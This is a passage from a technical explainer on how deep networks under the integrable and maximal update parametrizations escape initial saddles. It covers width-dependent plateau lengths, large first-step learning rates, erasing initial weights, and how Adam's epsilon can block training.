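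Backpropagation reuses the forward matrices, which is harmless in the first backward pass. After one step, however, the activations might depend on the matrices that are about to multiply them. Hajjar and colleagues handle this with the Tensor Program method, which tracks one random variable for each vector of m numbers in the calculation. The method's main theorem, used here in the form stated by Yang and Hu, guarantees that averages over the units converge to expectations of those variables. In a stuck network, the vectors that the initial matrices multiply in the middle layers have mostly become constants, which cannot depend on the matrices. Any dependence would also be scaled by the factor of 1/√m that the initial matrix has in this parametrization.

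The same argument should cover small batches of fixed size, because each batch update is the average of its single-example updates, all of which vanish.

### Which activations the result covers

Tanh, GELU and ELU (a smooth relative of ReLU that goes slightly negative) satisfy the conditions on σ. Three other kinds of activation need separate treatment.

The slopes of ReLU and leaky ReLU jump at zero, so neither satisfies the smoothness assumption. The signal sizes are still the same as for tanh, and the effects in the table have the same powers of m. Hajjar and colleagues expect the proposition to hold under weaker assumptions and found the same behaviour in their experiments. The need for smoothness is more plausibly a limit of the proof technique than a sign that these networks behave differently.

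Setting matrices to zero as a shortcut can give the wrong answer for ReLU. ReLU's slope at exactly zero is undefined, and software usually sets it to zero. If W² is exactly zero, the network then has no gradient in such an implementation, even with three weight layers. With small random weights, about half the units have a slope of one, and the network learns.

**Activations with σ(0) ≠ 0.** The sigmoid is the standard example. Its activations tend to 1/2 instead of zero, so the overlaps in the middle of the network do not vanish. The backward signal does not vanish in layer L, so the last hidden layer and the output both move on the first step. But the overlap between two vectors whose entries all equal 1/2 is 1/4 for any pair of inputs, so the movement is independent of the input, as Hajjar and colleagues note. For a small learning rate, the product formula gives a change in the output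 of about −0.27ηℓ′ for every ζ, so the first step only shifts the output by a constant.

The update to Wᴸ lets a backward signal reach layer L−1 on the second step, and the signal moves one layer further down on each step after that. When it reaches layer 2, the update to W² contains the overlap A¹, which depends on the input. The output can therefore start to distinguish inputs after L−1 steps. But the signal is the same for every unit in a layer, so a layer of a thousand units behaves like a single unit.

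Nguyen and Pham proved a general version of this collapse for networks whose initial weights are independent, with any mean, and whose initial biases are equal within each layer. In the infinite-width limit, with four or more weight layers and under regularity conditions, all the units in any one hidden layer other than the first and last compute the same function of the input throughout training. With five or more weight layers, the weights within each of matrices 3 to L−1 also all shift by the same amount, so each of these matrices has in effect one trained parameter. When the initial weights have mean zero and σ(0) = 0, the shared function is zero and the network is stuck.

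**Activations with zero slope at zero.** Squared ReLU has σ(0) = 0 and is smooth enough for the proposition to cover networks with four or more weight layers, but with this activation the effect of the first update already vanishes at three weight layers as the width m grows. In that case, the pre-activations of layer 2 have size m^(−1/2), and the slope of squared ReLU there is of the same order. The scaled backward signal in layer 2 contains that slope as a factor, so it shrinks like m^(−1/2), whereas with tanh it would stay at order one. The effect of the first update to W² is therefore also of order m^(−1/2). The effects of the updates to the input and output weights are smaller, at m^(−1) and m^(−2) respectively.

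The learning-rate exponents that Hajjar and colleagues derived for activations of this type agree. For an activation of degree p, the exponent that would give the first update to an intermediate matrix an effect of order one is

c = −1 − (1 + p + … + p^(L−1))/2

With L = 2 and p = 2 this is −5/2, while the naive value is −2, so the naive rate is too small by a factor of √m, or 32 at width 1,024. With p = 1 the formula gives −2, so the naive rate is correct for ReLU with three weight layers.

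Later steps do not help the squared-ReLU network either. In the forward pass, each past update to W² contributes A¹ times m g², which vanishes, and in the backward pass, the average of products in layer 2 vanishes. The zero-matrix argument is a shorter way to reach the same result, because the backward signal at layer 2 is the output weight times σ′(0), which is zero. A network with two weight layers does not have this problem, because its first-layer pre-activations have order one and so are not near the flat point at zero.

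Networks with independent zero-mean weights can therefore start learning under the naive rates with up to three weight layers if the activation σ has a nonzero slope at zero, and with up to two if its slope there is zero.

### Global convergence results stop at the same depth

Nguyen and Pham's global convergence theorems are consistent with this threshold, because for independent initial weights they cover at most three weight layers. The theorem for three weight layers assumes that the slope of the second hidden layer's activation is nonzero everywhere, which excludes squared ReLU.

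If the output weights are trained, the same theorem also requires the initial loss to be strictly lower than the loss of a network whose last layer receives zero input. Independent zero-mean weights make that input zero in the limit, so the two losses are equal and the condition fails. The theorem therefore covers this initialization only when the output weights stay fixed at their random initial values. The count of update sizes shows that a network with trained output weights also leaves its starting point, but this does not imply that it reaches the lowest loss.

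The proofs by Nguyen and Pham require the first layer's units to be varied enough to represent any function of the input, and this variety must persist through to the last hidden layer. In deeper networks, independent weights generally remove it in the middle layers, so the theorem for arbitrary depth uses correlated weights.

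## How long a network of finite width stays near its starting point

Hajjar and colleagues proved that the output of an integrable network with four or more weight layers stays at its initial value if the width m goes to infinity while the number of training steps stays fixed. At a finite width, such a network normally does start to learn eventually. Its escape time is the training time it needs before its output has changed by a fixed amount. A rough calculation suggests that this time grows like log m with four weight layers and like √m with five, and that each further layer adds another factor of √m.

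### How close the starting point is to a saddle

A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A deep network is normally at a saddle when all its weights are zero, so a network with very small weights starts near one.

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how near. A deep linear network multiplies its weight matrices together with no activation function. Its output is linear in the input, but the loss is still a complicated function of the weights. They drew every weight from a zero-mean Gaussian with variance m^(−γ), so a larger γ means smaller weights. The standard deviation is 1/√m when γ = 1 and 1/m when γ = 2.

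For a network with L hidden layers, the distances from the starting point, ignoring constants, are:

| Variance exponent | Distance to the nearest global minimum | Distance to the nearest saddle |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 1 − 1/(L+1) up to 1 | m^(−(1−γ)L/2) | m^((1−γ)/2) |
| γ = 1 | order 1 | order 1 |
| γ above 1 | order 1 | m^(−(γ−1)/2) |

The lowest value of γ in the table is equivalent to the NTK parametrization, apart from a change of learning rate, and γ = 1 is equivalent to the maximal update parametrization. Values below the lowest one would make the initial output grow without bound as the width increases. With four weight matrices and width 1,024, the NTK network starts about 0.07 from a global minimum and about 2.4 from a saddle. A network of the same size with γ = 2 starts about 0.03 from a saddle and at a distance of order 1 from the nearest minimum.

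When γ is below 1, each matrix stretches the signals that pass through it, so a tiny change to one matrix changes the output enough to fit the data. Setting the input and output matrices to zero reaches a saddle, because the gradient for any matrix contains the product of all the others, and at least one of those is now zero. These two matrices each have m entries, up to a constant factor, so the squared length of this move is about m × m^(−γ).

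Similarly, an integrable network with at least four weight layers reaches a stationary point if W² is changed so that it maps the first layer's activations to zero, and Wᴸ is changed so that its transpose maps the last layer's backward signal to zero. For a single training example, each change has size about 1/√m.

Jacot and colleagues also trained linear networks with four weight matrices to reproduce a 5-by-5 matrix from 100 examples, using widths of 10, 100 and 1,000 and ten random starts for each. In the NTK regime, the plateaus, which are stretches of training where the loss barely changes, disappeared as the networks got wider. With γ = 1, plateaus remained but were about as long at width 1,000 as at width 100. With γ above 1, they lengthened as the width grew. So networks can start near a saddle even when their weights are not very small, and the problem with γ above 1 is that extra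 width moves the start closer to the saddle.

### Why some saddles are slow to leave

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and computes their product. If the target is 1 and the loss is (1 − ab)²/2, the loss near the origin is approximately 1/2 − ab. This curves downwards along the line a = b, so the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has a negative eigenvalue. Along this line, each weight grows at a rate approximately equal to the other's value, so both grow exponentially. Starting 100 times closer to the origin, which is a saddle point, therefore adds only log 100, or about 4.6, time units to the escape.

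With three weights, the loss near the origin is approximately 1/2 − abc. Every second derivative is now zero at the origin, so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, although the loss still falls if all three weights increase together. Each weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three start at 0.01, the initial rate is 0.0001, and the weights take about 50 time units to double. Starting 100 times closer to the origin makes doubling take 100 times as long.

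Deep linear networks behave in the same way. Jacot and colleagues show that the Hessian of the loss at the origin has negative eigenvalues if there are two weight matrices. If there are more than two, all derivatives of the loss up to order L vanish there, and deeper networks escape more slowly.

### The escape law

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extended this to networks with activation functions in which only some layers start small. Suppose that the first r weight matrices each shrink the signal by a factor of about ε, and that the others roughly preserve it. As ε goes to zero, the escape time is

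- constant, for r = 1
- of order log(1/ε), for r = 2
- of order ε^(−(r−2)), for r ≥ 3.

The power of ε depends on the number of small matrices and not on the total depth, which affects only the constant in front.

The law is easiest to derive for a chain with one unit per layer and no activation function. Let r of its weights start at ε. They have equal gradients, so they stay equal, and v can stand for their common value. Let k be the product of the other weights, which hardly move during the escape, so that the chain multiplies its input by kv^r. If the input has variance 1 and Γ is the average product of input and target, then gradient descent with very small steps follows

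dv/dt = k(Γ − kv^r) v^(r−1)

The bracket is the part of the target that the chain has not yet fitted. The factor v^(r−1) comes from the other small weights, which the gradient has to pass through. Early in training kv^r is negligible, which leaves dv/dt ≈ kΓv^(r−1). Integrating from ε to a threshold θ gives the escape time:

- (θ − ε) / (kΓ), for r = 1
- log(θ/ε) / (kΓ), for r = 2
- (ε^(−(r−2)) − θ^(−(r−2))) / ((r−2)kΓ), for r ≥ 3

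Most of the proof shows that a full network behaves like this chain. Near the saddle, the gradient for each matrix is close to a rank-one matrix (a column times a row). The small matrices therefore grow along a single path from input to output, however many units there are.

The weight matrices also grow at about the same rate. In a linear network, gradient descent with very small steps conserves the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring matrices. With a nonlinear activation function σ, this difference can change, but only by an amount that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is a pre-activation. For tanh and small z, this expression is about −2z³/3, or −0.00002 at z = 1/32. The change stays negligible until the network has left the saddle.

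The theorem requires a smooth activation with σ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at zero, which includes tanh and GELU but not ReLU. It applies to the squared loss, a single output and training by infinitely small steps. The target must also be linearly correlated with the inputs. In a full network, Γ is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each input by its target and averaging over the data. If Γ is zero, the escape depends on weaker, higher-order effects and follows a different timescale. Rawal and DeWeese point out that the known guarantees of fast escape under noise assume negative curvature, so noise in the gradients may not help the network escape either.

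Their simulations agree closely with the law. For each r from 1 to 6, they fitted one constant at the smallest ε and used it to predict the escape times at larger ε. At r = 4, the fitted constant drifted by less than 10% as the starting scale rose from 12% to 60% of the threshold, and the drift was almost identical for tanh, GELU and SiLU, a smooth activation. When they rotated two components of the target to make them partly cancel, the escape time grew in proportion to 1/Γ. Across 18 such conditions, a formula based on Γ was off by 0.8% on average, while three formulas that ignored the cancellation were off by 38% to 49%. The law also held with ordinary and stochastic gradient descent, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

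Independent work on linear networks in which every matrix starts small supports these results. Jacot and colleagues found a logarithmic escape time for two weight matrices and the same power law for more than two. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) derives all three cases for random Gaussian weights.

### An estimate for the integrable parametrization

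The following application of the escape law is a heuristic, because the theorem does not cover this network.

With naive learning rates, the integrable network differs from the maximal update network only in its L−1 intermediate matrices, which start smaller by a factor of √m, so r = L−1 and ε = m^(−1/2).

With these values, the escape time is constant for three weight layers, of order log m for four, and of order m^((L−3)/2) for five or more. The escape time therefore starts to depend on width at four layers, the same threshold as before.

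In the size calculation for the first training step, the largest effect was m^(−(L−2)/2), on layer 2. The chain's initial growth rate, ε^(r−1), is the same power of m. Training must therefore run for about m^((L−3)/2) time units to change an intermediate matrix by as much as its starting strength of m^(−1/2).

The table shows the chain formula with k = Γ = 1 and a threshold of 1/2.

| Weight layers | Small matrices | Growth with width | m = 256 | m = 1,024 | m = 4,096 |
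|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | none | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | log m | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3 | √m | 14 | 30 | 62 |
| 6 | 4 | m | 126 | 510 | 2,050 |
| 7 | 5 | m^(3/2) | 1,360 | 10,900 | 87,400 |

One time unit is 1/η steps, where η is the base learning rate. With η = 0.1 and width 1,024, the delay would be about 28 steps for four weight layers, 300 for five, 5,100 for six and 109,000 for seven.

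By this estimate, a network with four weight layers is stuck in the infinite-width limit but barely delayed in practice, since its delay would reach 10 time units only at a width of about two billion. With seven weight layers, the delay could use up an entire training budget at ordinary widths, and quadrupling the width makes the delay eight times longer.

The loss curve gives little warning of when a plateau will end. With six weight layers at width 1,024, the small weights take 384 of the 510 time units to double from 1/32 to 1/16. At that point the chain's output is only about 0.000015. The weights grow from 1/16 to 1/2 in the remaining 126 units, and nearly all of the visible change comes at the end. The exact threshold therefore matters little in deep networks. Lowering it from 1/2 to 1/4 shortens the estimate from 510 to 504. Tracking how much the intermediate matrices shrink the signals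 shows progress during a plateau better than tracking the loss does.

The constants matter more. With a target of Γ = 0.1, escape takes ten times as long as the table suggests. GELU has a slope of 1/2 at zero. Even if larger initial weights compensate for this, as in the experiments by Hajjar and colleagues, each weight receives half the gradient and changing it has half the effect on the signal, so the chain formula gives an escape time four times as long as for tanh.

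One reason to be careful with these numbers is that Rawal and DeWeese put the small matrices first, whereas the integrable network has them in the middle. The order of the weights doesn't matter in the one-unit chain, but in a network it changes the signal. If the first matrix is small, every layer is nearly linear during the plateau. The integrable network's first hidden layer has pre-activations of order one, so its nonlinearity takes full effect.

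The natural replacement for Γ is therefore the correlation of the target with the first layer's activations. One would multiply each example's activation vector by its target, average over the examples, take the length of the result and divide by √m. This can be nonzero even if the target has no linear correlation with the input. But with tanh, no biases and symmetrically distributed inputs, the activations are odd functions of the input, so an even target, such as the product of two input coordinates, gives zero.

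The theorem also holds the width fixed as ε shrinks, so its constants may depend on the width. In the integrable network, ε and the width change together. For example, the output weights start out unrelated to the last layer's activations, which makes the initial output smaller than ε^r by a factor of about √m. This probably lengthens the escape by only a constant factor. By the estimates in the proof, the network's overlap with the target grows at a rate of about ε^(2r−2), almost regardless of its initial size. The overlap should therefore reach ε^r after about ε^(−(r−2)) time units, which is no longer than the escape takes.

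The theorem does not cover ReLU networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies ReLU networks in which all matrices start small. Each direction out of the saddle has its own speed, but the escape time depends on the starting size in the same way along all of them. This dependence is logarithmic for networks with two weight matrices and follows the power law above for networks with more. It would be surprising if ReLU networks with small intermediate matrices escaped much faster.

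### Fixed training time or rescaled training time

Whether the infinite-width limit of these networks is worth studying depends on how one treats training time. Jacot and colleagues note that for γ above 1, nothing happens in a finite number of steps as the width goes to infinity. If the number of training steps is fixed, the case Yang and Hu had in mind, one can reasonably conclude that this limit is uninformative, because it does not show what a finite-width network would learn after its delay.

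The alternative is to let the training time grow with the delay and to measure time from the escape. Jacot and colleagues prove that, in deep linear networks of fixed width, the path of the weights measured this way converges to a limit as the initial weights shrink to zero. Along this limiting path, the network behaves like one with a single unit per layer, whatever its actual width, so every weight matrix has rank one. They prove that this happens with probability one for networks with up to three weight matrices and with probability at least one half for deeper networks, where they conjecture that the probability is also one.

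They further conjecture that training then approaches a second saddle, leaves it by raising the rank to two, and continues like this until the network fits the data. If so, gradient descent from small initial weights explores low-rank solutions first. They tested this consequence by training linear networks to reconstruct a 30-by-30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries. In the NTK regime, the learned matrices had almost full rank and predicted the missing entries no better than guessing zero for all of them. With much smaller initial weights, the error on the missing entries approached zero. The task strongly favours low-rank solutions, so the result is better evidence that the bias exists than that it is useful in general.

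ReLU networks have a weaker form of this bias. Bantzis and colleagues show that in the fastest direction out of the saddle, the matrices nearer the output are close to rank one. In layer l, the squared singular values other than the largest make up at most an order 1/√l fraction of the total. Early layers can have higher rank. For eight points on a circle with alternating targets, the fastest direction out of the saddle for a network with three weight matrices has a first matrix of rank two and a speed of 0.5, compared with 0.414 for the best rank-one direction. In their simulations, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction. The behavior of ReLU networks at later saddles is still a conjecture.

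Depth can also help after the escape. Watanabe and colleagues study how quickly the loss falls in deep linear networks, counting time from the escape. If much of the target depends on directions in which the inputs vary little, the loss follows a steeper power law in deeper networks. On easier tasks, depth does not change the exponent.

These results apply only partly to the integrable network. Its first matrix does not start small, so it should keep most of its random initial values through the plateau, and only the intermediate matrices should be close to rank one when the plateau ends. The preference for low rank also has less effect when the network has a single output. Rawal and DeWeese found that several components of a target emerge together in one escape in that case. It is more plausible that each component has its own plateau, as in the linear theory, when the network has several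 outputs.

The low-rank bias does not require a delay that grows with width. Multiplying the intermediate weights of a maximal update network by a fixed number such as 1/10 would also start it near a saddle. With six weight layers, the chain formula then gives a delay of 48 time units at every width.

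## Starting the training with a very large first learning rate

The gradient of a deep integrable network is so small that it takes an enormous learning rate to change the weights substantially. Hajjar and colleagues proved that the rate must also be reduced after the first step.

### How large the first rate must be

The first step is meant to bring the pre-activations of every layer to order one. If it succeeds, the activations entering layer l on the next forward pass have order one, because the layers below have changed too. But the update to Wˡ is a product of the untrained network's activations xˡ⁻¹ and backward signal gˡ. Both are small, because xˡ⁻¹ has passed through l−2 matrices with entries of size 1/m, and gˡ has passed through L−l such matrices.

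Together that makes L−2 matrices, which is every intermediate matrix except Wˡ itself. Each has shrunk the update by √m, so the learning rate must be m^((L−2)/2) times the naive m². The position of the layer has dropped out, and one rate serves all the intermediate layers. For the input weights, the backward signal has passed through all L−1 intermediate matrices, and for the output weights the activations have. Their rate must be m^((L−1)/2) times the naive m. The first-step learning rates are therefore

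η m^((L+1)/2), for input and output weights

η m^((L+2)/2), for intermediate weights

The table below compares them with the naive rates for six hidden layers of 1,024 units and η = 1. The last column applies to code that stores the weights W without a separate factor of 1/m.

| Weights | Naive rate | First-step rate | Ratio | First-step rate for stored W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10³ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
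| Intermediate | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Output | 10³ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁴ |

A first learning rate of 10¹² is reasonable here because the gradient it multiplies is about 10⁻¹². In every layer, the first-step rate scales inversely with the typical gradient with respect to the trainable parameters w, so each parameter changes by about ηℓ′ regardless of width.

With an activation of degree p > 1, the signals shrink faster than with ReLU, so the first learning rates must be larger. Let S = 1 + p + … + p^(L−1). The exponent c is −1 − S/2 for intermediate weights, as in the earlier calculation for squared ReLU, and −(1 + S)/2 for input and output weights. ReLU has p = 1 and S = L, which gives the rates above. Squared ReLU with six hidden layers has S = 63, so at width 1,024 the rates are about 7 × 10⁹⁷ for intermediate weights and 2 × 10⁹⁶ for input and output weights, both above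 the single-precision maximum of about 3 × 10³⁸.

### Why the rate must drop after one step

After a successful first step, the signals have normal size and the gradients are no longer tiny. If the second step used the same learning rates, its effect on an intermediate layer would be too large by the factor the first step needed, 10⁶ in the example. For an activation without an upper limit, such as ReLU, these excess factors also multiply from layer to layer.

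Theorem 3.2 in the 2021 preprint by Hajjar and colleagues (Theorem 10 in the journal version) makes this precise for networks with three or more hidden layers. If the first and second updates each have an effect of order one in every layer, then the first step must use the exponents above and the second must use the naive ones. The proof assumes a smooth, non-negative activation of degree 2 or more that grows faster for positive inputs, such as squared ReLU, and a network without biases after the first layer. The loss derivative must also stay away from zero at both steps. The first three inputs must be distinct, and neither consecutive pair may be orthogonal. The proof does not cover ReLU, for which the size calculation and experiments support the result.

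Using a constant rate between the two also fails. A network with four weight layers can be reduced to a chain with one unit per layer, in which two small weights start at 1/√m. If every step uses R times the naive rate, and the base learning rate and the error are both about 1, each step multiplies the small weights by roughly 1 + R. When R does not depend on the width, the number of steps the weights need to reach order one grows like log m, so after any fixed number of steps, a wide enough network still has not started learning. When R grows with the width, the weights reach order one in a few steps, but the next step is then too large by a factor of R.

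The loss function affects how large a learning rate a network can tolerate. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, studied networks with ordinary 1/√m weights and a single learning rate for all layers. With squared error, training diverges in the wide limit if the rate shrinks more slowly than 1/m. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the derivative with respect to each output is at most 1 in size. The outputs can then grow without limit while the activations stay stable, as long as the rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m. If it shrinks more slowly than that, the hidden activations explode under either loss. With cross-entropy, a network could therefore tolerate a rate that stays too high for the output weights, but this would not protect the hidden layers of an integrable network.

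### What the first step achieves

Training starts if the first step uses the large rates and all later steps use the naive rates. Theorem 4.1 (Theorem 13 in the journal) covers the same kind of activation and assumes that the loss derivative is nonzero when the output is zero. Under these conditions, as the width grows, the output tends to zero before training, to a finite nonzero value after one step, and to a finite value after two.

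The new output is the sum of one part from the initial output weights and another from their update. For powers of ReLU, both parts have the sign opposite to ℓ′, so they cannot cancel, and the output moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The theorem covers only two steps and does not guarantee that the network will fit the data.

A very large first learning rate gets training started by amplifying the random fluctuations of the weights. The usual mean-field description omits these fluctuations because they vanish in the infinite-width limit.

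Hajjar and colleagues remark that a more technical proof could give a similar result for activations such as tanh and GELU, which act as linear functions in the untrained network. Their signal sizes match those of ReLU, but the size calculation doesn't include how much the signals overlap. After the first step, the activations of layer 2 are roughly proportional to the old backward signal g², and the update to W³ passes on only the part of its input that overlaps with the old activations x². In a network that is linear from layer 2 onwards, this overlap is roughly proportional to the sum of h²ⱼg²ⱼ over the units, which equals the initial output exactly and is therefore nearly zero.

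The overlap is therefore about √m times smaller than the sizes of the two vectors suggest, and the same happens at each later matrix up to Wᴸ. ReLU avoids this because its activations are never negative and the units with a nonzero backward signal are the ones that were already active. For tanh and GELU, one step with a fixed base rate is probably not enough in the infinite-width limit. At width 1,024, the overlap is only about 32 times smaller per layer, and a larger base rate can make up for that. This may partly explain why the method still works for these activations in the experiments by Hajjar and colleagues, who tune the base rate of each intermediate layer.

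### The procedure

In practice, the method has five steps:

1. Draw the weights at size 1/m after the first layer, multiplied by the constant that suits the activation. Leave out the biases after the first layer.
2. Compute the gradient on a large first batch. Hajjar and colleagues used 512 examples.
3. Update every layer with the first-step rates.
4. Pass the second batch through the updated network, and adjust the base rate of each intermediate layer's first update until its pre-activations have an average size of 1. Do not let any base rate exceed 500.
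5. From the second step on, use the naive rates with an ordinary base rate, which was 0.01 in the experiments.

It makes sense to calibrate the layers in order, starting from layer 2, because each layer's pre-activations depend on the layers below. The initial part of each intermediate matrix contributes only about 1/√m, so the size of a layer's pre-activations is nearly proportional to its base rate. One measurement per layer is therefore almost enough, and the gradients from the first batch can be reused.

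If the first batch contains a single example, the update to each intermediate weight matrix is one column times one row, and it makes up almost all of the matrix afterward. Every input then produces the same pattern of pre-activations in layer 2, up to a multiplier. A batch of 512 allows up to 512 independent patterns. A single example can also produce no update at all, for instance if the loss is squared error and the target is zero.

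Without the calibration, the signals are too weak, because the product of the base rate, the loss derivative and the overlap, each typically 0.1 or less, shrinks them at every layer. If each of the five intermediate matrices in the example reduced the signal to a hundredth, the last pre-activations would be about 10⁻¹⁰. The network would again be near a saddle. Its distance from the saddle would no longer depend on the width, but the plateau could be just as long.

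The cap of 500 prevents very large first updates. If a layer reaches the cap, its pre-activations stay below the target size, and a deep network may still start learning slowly.

Calibration does not replace scaling the first-step learning rates by a power of the width m. With ReLU, the calibrated base rates settle at values that depend on depth but not on width, because the first-step rates already contain the right power of m. With the naive rates, the base rates would have to grow with the width, and in a deep network they would soon exceed any fixed cap. For a single network of known width, only the product of the base rate and the power of m matters, so the formula is mainly useful for adapting a working recipe to a different width.

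### Equivalence to erasing the initial weights

Hajjar and colleagues show that the large first step leads to almost the same network as the maximal update parametrization. The two networks differ only in what remains of the intermediate layers' initial weights.

With ReLU, multiplying an intermediate matrix by a positive constant multiplies the signals that pass through it by the same constant and doesn't change which units are active. The first gradient of each weight matrix in the integrable network is therefore a scaled-down copy of the gradient in a maximal update network with the same random draws. The large learning rate cancels this scaling exactly, so both networks receive the same first update to W.

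After that step, each intermediate matrix is the sum of its initial weights and an update that is the same in both networks. The initial weights contribute an amount of order one to the pre-activations in the maximal update network, but only about 1/√m in the integrable one. From the second step on, the two parametrizations have the same effective learning rates.

If we train a maximal update network for one step, multiply what is left of its initial intermediate weights by 1/√m, and continue training, its output from then on equals that of the integrable network with the large first step. This holds exactly at any finite width, provided the activation has degree 1 or more and there are no biases after the first layer. The base rate of the first step needs a small correction, because the two untrained networks have different outputs and therefore different loss derivatives. At width 1,024,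 the maximal update network starts with an output of about 1/32, so with squared error and a target of 1 the correction is about 3%.

Theorem 4.2 (Theorem 16 in the journal) is the infinite-width version. If one erases the initial intermediate weights completely after the first step, the outputs of the two networks converge to the same limit at every step. The proof again needs an activation of degree 2 or more.

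The finite-width result also gives an easier way to run the procedure. Taking the first step with 1/√m weights avoids a learning rate of 10¹² and signals of 10⁻⁸. This is the practical option for squared ReLU, because the learning rates needed to run the procedure directly do not fit in single precision. It only requires keeping a copy of the initial weights or the random seed that generated them.

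It is unclear whether erasing the initial weights is beneficial. Hajjar and colleagues suggest that a network that erases them might learn faster and be more robust to perturbations, but they call this speculative. Erasing the initial weights also allows individual weights to change substantially. In the integrable network, a typical intermediate weight changes by as much as its starting value, compared with only about 3% of it at width 1,024 under the maximal update parametrization.

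However, a random Gaussian matrix has full rank, so it carries many independent directions from layer to layer, which may keep training stable. Without it, the network depends on what was in the first batch. In the experiments, erasing the initial weights made the results depend much more on the choice of activation, with ReLU doing badly, and neither erasing nor keeping them was better in every case.

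### Optimizers that rescale each gradient

Most practitioners train with Adam, an optimizer that gives every weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, after the standard correction for averages that start at zero, a weight with gradient G changes by

−ηG / (|G| + ε)

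where ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

If |G| is much larger than ε, Adam's first step changes the weight by η in the direction that lowers the loss, even if G is small. The large first step achieves the same scaling manually, because its learning rates are the inverses of the typical gradient sizes. With Adam, a learning rate of order one for the trainable numbers w should therefore suffice in every layer of an integrable network.

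Adam also makes the switch that Theorem 3.2 calls for. Once the signals have normal size, the gradients grow by the same large factor, and Adam divides by the new size. Its running averages still include the tiny first gradient, but the second gradient is so much larger that the first has almost no effect. With the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999 for the two averages, the second change is about 0.74η.

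For code that stores W directly, the matching learning rate is η/m for intermediate and output weights and η for input weights. Haas and colleagues derive the same rule, a base rate divided by the number of inputs to each unit. In their deep fully connected networks with ordinary initial weights, the best single Adam rate typically fell at least as fast as 1/m. Adam's popular default of 0.001 is close to 1/m at width 1,024. If the rate stays at 0.001 as the network gets wider, the effect of each step on the hidden layers grows in proportion to the width.

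With tanh or GELU, Adam has the same lack of overlap as gradient descent, so its first step has an order-one effect only up to layer 2. But Adam keeps making full-size updates. By the second step, layer 2 has activations of normal size, and the new update to W³ overlaps with them. Layer 3 therefore starts to work one step after layer 2, and layer 4 one step after that. By this reasoning, the delay is about as many steps as there are layers, regardless of width.

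#### When the stabilizing constant blocks the step

If |G| is much smaller than ε, the change is about −(η/ε)G, which is ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η/ε. With η = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁸, that rate is 10⁶. At width m = 1,024, this is about m², the naive rate for intermediate weights, so the plateau returns.

The gradient sizes at initialization show when this happens. For an intermediate weight the gradient has size m^(−(L+2)/2) if the code keeps the factor 1/m separate, and m^(−L/2) if the code stores W. For input weights it is m^(−(L+1)/2) in both cases. At width 1,024, ignoring constants and the loss derivative:

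| Weight layers | Input weights | Intermediate, separate factor | Intermediate, stored W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 7 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With ε = 10⁻⁸, the intermediate weights are blocked in networks with five or more weight layers if the factor is separate, and in networks with seven or more if it is not. Two programs that compute the same function can therefore behave differently under Adam.

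Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed this effect in large language models in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*. They trained Transformers at fourteen widths from 128 to 16,384, with up to 26.8 billion parameters. The parametrization they call "mean-field" rewrites the maximal update rule. Its intermediate weights have an effective size of 1/√m, so its signals do not vanish, but its extra prefactors make the hidden gradients shrink like m^(−3/2), the fastest decline of the four parametrizations they compared.

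Three alternatives to ε = 10⁻⁹ each substantially improved the mean-field networks, and the gain grew with model size. The first lowered ε to 10⁻¹⁵, the second gave each layer its own ε that shrinks along with its gradients, and the third used a variant of Adam that replaces the division with an arctangent function and needs no ε. After these changes, parametrizations that are equivalent in theory also performed about equally well.

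Later work on Transformers supports scaling ε. *Don't be lazy* (2025) recommends matching ε to the size of the raw gradients, which shrink like 1/m in its setting. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) raised a single global ε to imitate the smaller gradients of larger models and found that updates began to vanish. Using a separate ε for each layer avoided the problem.

Such a rule is harder to use with an integrable network, whose gradients change size during training. With six hidden layers of 1,024 units, the intermediate gradients grow by a factor of about a million once the network has left its starting point. An ε that suits these later gradients would block the first step. Choosing ε to suit the first step is safer, although Everett and colleagues found that training can become unstable if ε is too small. The arctangent variant avoids the need to choose ε.

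#### Evidence from other plateaus

Direct evidence that Adam escapes quickly comes from networks whose loss is flat at the start for another reason. Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues studied networks much deeper than they are wide, where gradients and second derivatives typically vanish even with He initialization, in *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods* (2021). They used RMSprop, which rescales gradients as Adam does but does not average them.

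The analysis starts from a chain with one unit per layer and equal small weights. Under gradient descent, the escape time follows the same power law as in the saddle calculation, so it grows rapidly with the number of small weights. RMSprop divides the gradient by an average of its recent sizes. While the gradient grows, that average lags behind it, so the ratio of the gradient to the average stays above 1. The weights then grow at a steady speed or faster, whatever the depth. Adding random noise to gradient descent helped on the chain, but it remained orders of magnitude slower than RMSprop.

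The same contrast appeared in full networks. RMSprop trained a ReLU network with 128 layers of 32 units on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, while stochastic gradient descent had difficulty leaving the plateau. RMSprop also trained a 500-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without normalization or skip connections.

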